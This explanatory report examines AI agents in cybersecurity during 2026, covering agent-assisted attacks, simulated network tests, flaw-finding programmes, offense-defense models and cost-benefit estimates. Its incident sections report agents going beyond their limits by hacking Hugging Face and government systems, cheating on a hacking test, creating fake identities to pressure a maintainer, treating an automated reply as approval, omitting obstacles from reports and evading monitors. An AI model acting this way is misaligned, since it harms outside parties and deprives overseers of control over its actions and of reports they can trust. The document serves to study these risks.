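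An unreliable tool can still be worth using if each attempt takes little effort. Suppose a criminal attacks 100 organisations a month and breaks into 4% of them. If agents let the criminal attack 1,000 a month but only 1% of those attacks succeed, the number of victims still rises from 4 to 10. Vanderlee expects attackers to accept a lower success rate because the wider reach of their campaigns will probably make up for it.

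### Familiar weaknesses, more attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. Many of the attackers used free tools that security professionals had built to test clients' networks. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools did not let a typical attacker do anything they couldn't do otherwise (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). By this account, agents have so far made attacks more numerous and persistent, but not more sophisticated.

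The NCSC's annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, or weaknesses in remote services (ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*). Better passwords and fewer exposed systems would prevent many of these attacks, whether or not an agent carried them out. Organisations have known this for years, but weaknesses that went unexploited when attackers had to search by hand become more dangerous when searching takes little effort.

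Statistics from Google suggest that attacks requiring more skill are increasing too. Google counted an average of 11 zero-day exploits a month in 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025, with 22 in August. But one high month doesn't establish a trend, and the count doesn't separate exploits written with AI from the rest. Attackers might have used more zero-days without AI, or investigators might have become better at noticing them.

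Outsiders struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI. In late November 2026, an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down, but it kept paying pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, and cited its "speed and nature". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Ordinary automated tools can also be very fast, so the attack is weak evidence about agents until investigators publish more.

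### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures agents' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to get from initial access to full control. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

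Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in a 32-step attack. If each step has the same independent chance of success, an agent with about a 96% chance per step would complete the attack 30% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would complete it 72% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how models can go from occasional to regular success within months.

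The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, so the result was weak evidence of how agents would perform against a well-run company. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agents had to gain control of the research department's systems. In results published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer.

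Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms, which could matter a lot. If, for illustration, a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the agent, it would go undetected about 45% of the time over 15.4 hours and 11% of the time over 42.6 hours. In a five-hour attack it would go undetected 76% of the time, so faster agents would partly cancel the advantage of having people on watch.

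Other conditions made the test easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most companies now use, and no updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version, and that the public model has stricter protections.

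The test may understate the danger in one respect. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He also warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Still, the test makes it likely that good configuration alone is no longer enough. A company could also have an agent using the same model search its own network for a few hundred dollars, then close the routes the agent found, provided the developer gave the company access to the model.

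### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview first, through Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got the model in April 2026. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), and Anthropic extended access to another 150 organisations in 15 countries.

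CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that in October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other programme for security professionals and set up three levels of access. The Defense level covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. At the Red Team level, which is open only to organisations, users may also attack networks whose owners have given permission. The Specialized level has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. The US government helps Anthropic vet this group.

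Opening the Defense level to maintainers partly answers the objection that vetted access favours large companies. But vetting can't stop people from stealing access. Google's investigators dealt with several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up charges on a company's AI account, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. Underground sellers offer such stolen access to other criminals.

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. By then, more than 33,000 of these flaws had been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher, because it surveyed a limited number of partners. The survey produced no figure for how many of the flaws the partners repaired.

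Anthropic's public ledger of its findings does record repairs. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analysed it in September and again in November, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

| Anthropic's ledger | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
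|---|---:|---:|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Details made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and recorded only 15 more fixes. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The fixed flaws make up only about 0.6% of all findings, but Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those. Even the 4% figure may understate how quickly maintainers work, because some fixes may be missing from the ledger and many reports were only weeks old.

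Maintainers also have to sort real flaws from false alarms. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Maintainers and finders can disagree about whether a harmless-looking bug counts as a security flaw, but rejecting a report takes a volunteer's time whoever is right. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the resulting criticism of the project.

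Companies that search their own software for flaws can fix them faster. Mozilla said in April 2026 that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. That is more than the total number of fixes recorded in the public ledger by November. Mozilla has paid engineers and can send fixes to most users automatically. Glasswing has therefore probably done more for well-staffed software firms than the ledger shows, but less for the volunteer projects those firms also rely on.

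Of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only two. The project may have led to fixes before attackers found the flaws, or attackers might never have used most of them. Defenders can't know in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how many attacks the project prevents.

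### Automated repair

Agents can repair software flaws as well as find them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year competition for automated repair systems in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 unplanted flaws and supplied repairs for 11. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Researchers reviewed every fix before sending it to the maintainers.

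In each case, the number of repairs is much closer to the number of flaws found than it is in Anthropic's ledger. But a repair is useful only once the maintainers accept it and users install it. A repair can also break something else, especially in an old program that a company has adapted over many years. Companies often run outdated versions because upgrading might interrupt their business.

IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell programme tries to shorten this last stage. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java code. They adapt each repair to the older version a customer is running, so the customer needn't upgrade first. They have not named the affected code or said how severe the flaws were, so the programme's value is hard to judge. Organisations outside the programme have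 to wait for the public repair.

Defenders can also gain time without repairing anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC's advice includes taking unnecessary systems off the internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoys that waste an agent's time and reveal its presence. The agency expects defensive agents to become the best answer eventually, but puts basic security first while they mature. Some are already useful. For example, AI-assisted monitoring revealed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

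### When greater effort favours defence

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, an army with few soldiers leaves gaps along a border, and a larger invading force can find them. If both armies grow enough, the defender can eventually guard the whole border.

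A simple model applies this to software. Suppose a program has N flaws and each side independently finds a share q of them. If the defender repairs a share r of the flaws it finds, the number that the attacker knows about and can still use is, on average:

N × q × (1 − rq)

For a program with 1,000 flaws, the result depends heavily on r:

| Share each side finds (q) | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs 10% |
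|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 475 |
| 90% | 90 | 819 |
| 99% | 10 | 892 |

In this model, if the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker's position improves as both sides find more flaws, until each finds half of them, and then steadily worsens. If the defender repairs only 10% of the flaws it finds, the attacker keeps gaining. The balance turns towards defence only if the defender repairs more than half of what it finds, and if it repairs only slightly more than half, this happens only when both sides find nearly all the flaws.

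The 4% in Anthropic's ledger is far below that level, so volunteer projects seem to be on the early part of the curve, where better search by both sides mainly helps attackers. Mozilla's experience is more encouraging. The model also assumes that both sides search equally well, whereas Glasswing was meant to let defenders search first. That head start helps defenders little unless they repair the flaws they find. If defenders find half the flaws and attackers only a tenth, attackers have 50 usable flaws when defenders repair everything they find, but 95 when defenders repair only a tenth of it.

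In Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, the advantage eventually shifts from attackers to defenders, but they don't say when, and developers keep writing new code. If agents introduce flaws faster than defenders remove them, the number of flaws grows and the shift may never come. Even flawless software doesn't keep out an attacker who has an employee's password. The theory is therefore a reasonable basis for long-term optimism about software flaws, but much less so about other ways into an organisation.

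### Warnings about encryption

In early December 2026, officials and companies warned that AI might also weaken encryption, which keeps bank transfers, messages and medical records private. On 30 November, Anthropic had announced that an unreleased model had found a better way to attack structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind two major new encryption standards. Governments chose these standards to resist future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds one large enough. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the standards but had no practical consequences for today's systems.

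A group of cryptographers who reviewed the work found no practical break of any standard in use. Knodel (2026) explains in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that the proposed attack would take more computation than known attacks. The discovery therefore gave attackers no usable method. It may even help defenders, because Anthropic shared it privately with cryptographers before publishing it and the new standards can still be adjusted.

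On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. It said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* thinks the statements concern different questions, because attackers can't read well-encrypted data now but can store it and decrypt it years later. The NSA has not described the discoveries. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said two widely used kinds of encryption were affected, but Gongora points out in *Digital security* that no break of either has been confirmed.

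The decision to replace encryption also depends on timing, but over years instead of days. If data must stay secret for x years and replacement takes y years, an organisation is already late if someone will break the old encryption in fewer than x + y years. For example, a hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs 10 years to replace its encryption is already late if the old encryption will be broken in 2055. Dustin Moody, a cryptographer at the US standards agency, said that past replacements took 10 to 15 years, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026). Cloudflare already uses the new encryption methods for 73% of the human traffic on its network, so some services can move much faster than old hospital and banking systems.

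## Harm done by agents that no one told to do harm

Criminals and spies deliberately use agents to break into computer systems, but agents have also attacked systems without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test they were taking. In other cases that year, agents entered an Australian government website and the systems of three more organisations without permission. Most of the documented cases come from tests with some safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often an ordinary user's agent does harm.

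### Why vetting users is not enough

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra treats misuse and misalignment as separate causes of harmful hacking. Vetting can reduce misuse, but the expected number of harmful unsanctioned actions depends on how much people use agents:

T × r × (1 − d)

Here T is the number of tasks agents carry out, r is the average number of harmful actions they attempt per task, and d is the share of those attempts that safeguards stop. The formula does not include users' intentions. If the tasks are similar, a hospital that gives agents 1,000 tasks a day adds 100 times as much of this risk as a criminal who gives them 10.

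Vetting can increase the risk per task, because vetted users often get versions of an agent with fewer restrictions. The British institute AISI could switch off developers' classifiers because it was a trusted testing partner, and some of the agents it tested then targeted real people.

The benefits of agents also grow with the number of tasks, so heavier use doesn't necessarily make the harm outweigh the benefits. If an average task brings $2 of benefit and 50 cents of expected harm, doubling the number of tasks doubles the net gain. But the harm may fall on people who get none of the benefit, as it did with Hugging Face in OpenAI's test.

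### The 2026 incidents

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June the company began training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents running on one of them found unintended ways to reach the internet and exchange messages with agents working on other tasks. In July, OpenAI gave the agents ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

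Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but some kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked how a solver found each answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

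Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One of them stopped, then carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. Refusals by individual agents offer limited protection in a large group, because if 1,000 agents each have a 99% chance of refusing, about ten will still go ahead.

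In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI models accessed non-public Australian government data in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* (2026).

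Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its hacking tests. A configuration mistake had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet, so the agents didn't have to escape from a sealed one. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The problem therefore extends beyond one company's models and one kind of mistake.

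### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

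In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

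The 10 runs were not independent either, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity. If that agent had behaved differently, the total might have been much lower.

### Why test rates vary so much

AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. It measured how often the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organisations rely on) against targets outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which systems were in scope.

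GPT-6 Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An approval step is therefore useful only if someone answers clearly.

GPT-6 Astra looks better in OpenAI's own tests. In one, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a forbidden shortcut to especially hard ExploitGym tasks to see whether the model would attack it. Another placed the model in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI also simulated the model's use on its employees' coding tasks. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for higher-severity misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times in 54,218 tasks, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

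| Test | What testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AISI's simulation | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's hardest ExploitGym tasks | Runs with a substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulated offices | Misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | Higher-severity flags per task | 0.13% | 0.06% |

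GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about 400 times as high in one of these tests as in another, so no single test gives a general rate for the model. The comparison between the two models also depends on the test. AISI counted only completed attacks, so GPT-6 Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater hacking skill, not just a stronger tendency to break rules.

None of these figures shows how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Few people ask an agent to solve a nearly impossible hacking problem with its safeguards off. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results.

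Problems that a test would reveal could still go unnoticed in ordinary use. AISI read its agents' records after the alarm, but a user who gets a working program may never check how the agent made it. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower than in these tests, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

### From rare failures to frequent harm

Suppose honest users give agents 20 million tasks a day, and the agents attempt something seriously harmful once in every million tasks. That makes 20 attempts a day, or 7,300 a year. If safeguards stop 99% of them, 73 a year still succeed.

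Ordinary testing would probably miss a failure this rare. A developer who tried the agent on 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful attempts. If testers see no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

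Safer models don't necessarily reduce total harm. If a new model halves the failure rate but people use it for three times as many tasks, the number of failures rises by 50%.

In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra received one higher-severity flag for roughly every 1,600 tasks. At 20 million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 12,500 flags a day. Most would probably involve no serious damage, since OpenAI's examples include giving an automated process broader permissions than it needed. If one flagged action in 1,000 caused real harm, that would be about 12 harmful actions a day. OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding work differs from what outside customers do, so this calculation shows only how quickly small rates add up.

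Unsanctioned action is easier to correct than misuse in one respect. Copies of a model share the same training, so a developer that finds a fault can retrain the model or switch it off on every system the developer controls. When a developer adds a safeguard against misuse, a malicious user may look for a way around it. But shared training also means that one fault can affect many agents at once, as it did at Hugging Face.

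### Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had some of the necessary safeguards before July but did not use them in the test. OpenAI estimates in its report that the monitors it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had also seen agents gain forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

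OpenAI then paused some model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment, and was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its report on 26 August.

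OpenAI also began rewarding models in training for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. If a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools.

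Even after these measures, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Customers waited nearly two months for a replacement, but they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they missed only the replacement's improvements over that model.

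### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state claims that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its work and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a community or to many people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. No court has ruled on the claims.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK stresses that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody can calculate a rate from this number without knowing how many tests the company ran.

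Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

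The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support Pusateri's claim that the problem is common, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI says in its *Path to Astra* announcement that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the attack is weaker evidence against those products, but stronger evidence that OpenAI could have tested its models more safely.

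California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from any misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court found 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued. According to the model's system card, as quoted by thezvi, the company applied its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI also tightened internal security against human misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the model.

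The model itself did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which makes problems harder for users to notice, and it was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI was therefore relying mainly on stopping more of the model's harmful attempts rather than on the model making fewer.

The new model is also likely to lead people to use agents more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If lower costs led people to give agents three times as many tasks and the rate of harmful attempts per task stayed the same, safeguards would have to cut the share of those attempts that get through by two-thirds to keep total harm from rising.

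## Attempts to weigh benefits and risks in numbers

Economists compare a new medicine with an epidemic by converting both into one unit, usually human wellbeing. They can then calculate the break-even risk, at which expected harm equals expected benefit. The most relevant calculations deal with science as a whole and with AI far stronger than today's agents, so their results need adapting. In most of them, the answer depends more on a small chance of human extinction than on ordinary disasters.

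### The value of a year of science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether the world would be better off if science stopped for one year. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring on what he calls the time of perils, in which small groups could engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. Stopping for a year would delay both the benefits and the danger.

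He begins with a simplified family. A child is born just as the time of perils starts, and from then on everyone has an extra chance d each year of dying in a biological catastrophe. By delaying science for a year, the parent could spare the child one year of this risk. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so the year of danger costs 2dU, where U is the wellbeing in one lifetime. Discoveries spread so slowly that only the grandchild benefits from the year of science. If x is the grandchild's proportional gain from higher income and y the gain from better health, science should continue as long as:

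2dU < (x + y)U

The break-even value of d is therefore (x + y)/2.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. He values a year of healthy life as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people for a year, so each person's yearly income gain, x, is worth about 0.125% of a year of healthy life. He also credits science with 56% of the steady rise in life expectancy, or 0.19 years of life for each year of science, so the proportional gain in life expectancy, y, is about 0.26%. The break-even risk is then about 0.19% a year. This figure doesn't depend heavily on how he values life against money, because most of the benefit is longer life. If a year of life were worth three times as much income as he assumes, the break-even risk would fall only to about 0.15%.

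His full model covers everyone on Earth. It assumes that discoveries take 20 years to become technologies and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread worldwide in weeks or months. It also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends stop being a useful guide. With these assumptions, the break-even risk is 0.1545% a year, which Clancy also rounds to 0.16%. It falls to 0.1315% in a version where health gains shrink over time and the population levels off. Among 8 billion people, these rates equal 11 to 12 million additional deaths a year. For comparison, The Economist put excess deaths from covid-19 in 2021 at about 10 million.

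### Forecasts of biological catastrophe

Nobody can measure the danger of technologies that don't exist yet, so Clancy relies on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together superforecasters, who have a strong record in short-term forecasting contests, and specialists in the relevant risks. For biology, he uses forecasts from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts, who debated one another and then revised their answers. The median superforecaster saw a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median expert put the chance at 10.25%.

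Clancy converts these answers into yearly mortality by assuming, for example, that a pandemic killing between 10% and 99.9% of people would kill 20% on average. He expresses the return on science as how much more good a dollar does when spent on research than when given to someone earning $50,000 a year:

| Forecast | Added mortality per year | Deaths per year among 8 billion people | Return, simple health model | Return, realistic health model |
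|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No new danger | 0 | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | About 170,000 | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | About 3.1 million | 239 | 48 |

Even the experts' forecast is only about a quarter of the simple model's break-even risk, so faster science is worth the danger if these forecasts are roughly right and extinction is impossible.

The forecasts may be out of date. Clancy first drafted his report in 2023, before AI models outscored virologists at troubleshooting experiments or wrote working programs for laboratory robots. If AI has made the future danger three to four times what the experts expected, the estimated benefits no longer outweigh the risks.

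A break-even figure can also be used to check a new forecast quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that experts came to believe AI had raised the chance of a major man-made epidemic to 1.5% a year. If the epidemic killed 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, this risk would add an average of 1.5% × 1% = 0.015% to yearly mortality, a tenth of the break-even level. The epidemic would have to kill about 11% of humanity, nearly 900 million people, to cancel the benefits of science. Epidemics as deadly as covid-19 would hardly affect the result, even if they were several times as frequent.

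This looks callous, but the calculation weighs rare disasters against small improvements in the lives of billions of people over many decades.

### How extinction reverses the result

Extinction is different because it also prevents everything that would have come later. In Clancy's reading of the tournament, the experts put the yearly chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen, once the time of perils begins, at 0.0229% (1 in 4,375), while the superforecasters put it at about 0.00016% (1 in 625,000). The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 140, compared with a factor of 18 for added mortality.

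Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the present world's total wellbeing. If L is the value of the future that extinction would destroy, and e is the yearly chance of extinction, each additional year of danger brings an expected loss of roughly e × L. In the realistic health model with the experts' forecasts, the net benefit of a year of science is about 0.02 years, or eight days, of the world's wellbeing. A 1-in-4,375 chance of losing a future worth 95 years is an equal expected loss, since 95/4,375 is also about 0.02. Stopping science for a year would therefore be better if the future is worth more than 95 years. With the superforecasters' estimate, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years for stopping to be better.

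Most people would probably say that humanity has more than 95 good years ahead, so the answer can depend on whether the calculation uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. The rate at which it discounts later generations also matters. Stopping is better at any discount rate below about 1.4% a year with the experts' forecasts, but only below about 0.05% with the superforecasters'. At 1.1%, the lowest rate in the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, stopping is therefore better with the experts' forecasts and continuing is better with the superforecasters'.

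Without discounting the future, very unlikely outcomes can dominate the calculation. Clancy notes that a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth at least a million years of the present world's wellbeing. Even the tiny extinction risk estimated by the superforecasters would then outweigh all the benefits of a year of science.

Clancy sides with the superforecasters and thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that they are right. He notes that participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction. Those who worried most about AI also gave much higher estimates for natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier study, experts' central forecasts implied 2.75 biological attacks by certain groups between 2013 and 2022, and there was apparently one. None of this is strong evidence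 about extinction, because people who are good at predicting other forecasters may simply hold conventional views, and a single count of small attacks can't test a forecast about the end of civilisation.

Clancy concludes that there is about a 6% chance that the risk of extinction makes faster science a mistake. Even that could cancel the benefits if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years, because a 6% chance of facing the extinction risk that experts estimate is roughly a 1-in-70,000 chance of extinction for each additional year of danger. But he thinks faster science is just as likely to shorten the time of perils by producing better defences, which could offset the loss. He declines to calculate an overall answer because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

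### What carries over to AI agents

Clancy's comparison between a year of progress and a year of danger applies to agents if someone can estimate how much agents change each. In his model, science and danger advance together, but agents could advance one more than the other. Suppose widespread use of agents gave the world an extra half-year of science but brought the time of perils forward by two years. The benefit would halve and the danger would double, so the break-even risk would fall to roughly a quarter of its former level, or 0.04% a year, which is about what the biosecurity experts forecast. An agent that does routine laboratory planning for novices might have such a ratio, while one that proves theorems would hardly bring the danger closer.

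One of Clancy's arguments for continuing scientific research is also a reason to limit AI agents. He considers it possible that published papers already contain the discoveries needed to engineer a pandemic, and that malicious people can't use them until AI improves. In that case, stopping basic research would sacrifice its benefits without delaying the danger, so research should continue however large the risk. But withholding the relevant abilities from agents could delay the danger.

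Agents may also help with defence. In the model, there is a 2% chance each year of leaving the present era, so the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it a year early adds about one-fiftieth to the total danger. An agent that brought the time of perils forward by a year would still reduce the overall risk of extinction if it permanently cut the yearly risk by more than about 2%, for example by speeding up vaccine design. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science reduces ordinary mortality risks by only 0.26%, so general progress probably wouldn't be enough, and the agent would have to be unusually useful to defenders.

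Clancy's estimate of the benefits is harder to apply to agents. Agents can deliver software in weeks, and earlier benefits are more certain than those that arrive in 74 years. But Clancy could draw on decades of data on science, income and life expectancy. For agents, there is evidence of more code and some new proofs, but not yet of higher incomes or longer lives. His model also leaves out hacking and agents acting without authorization, so a break-even figure for biology covers only part of the risk from a general-purpose agent.

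### When to stop using a dangerous AI

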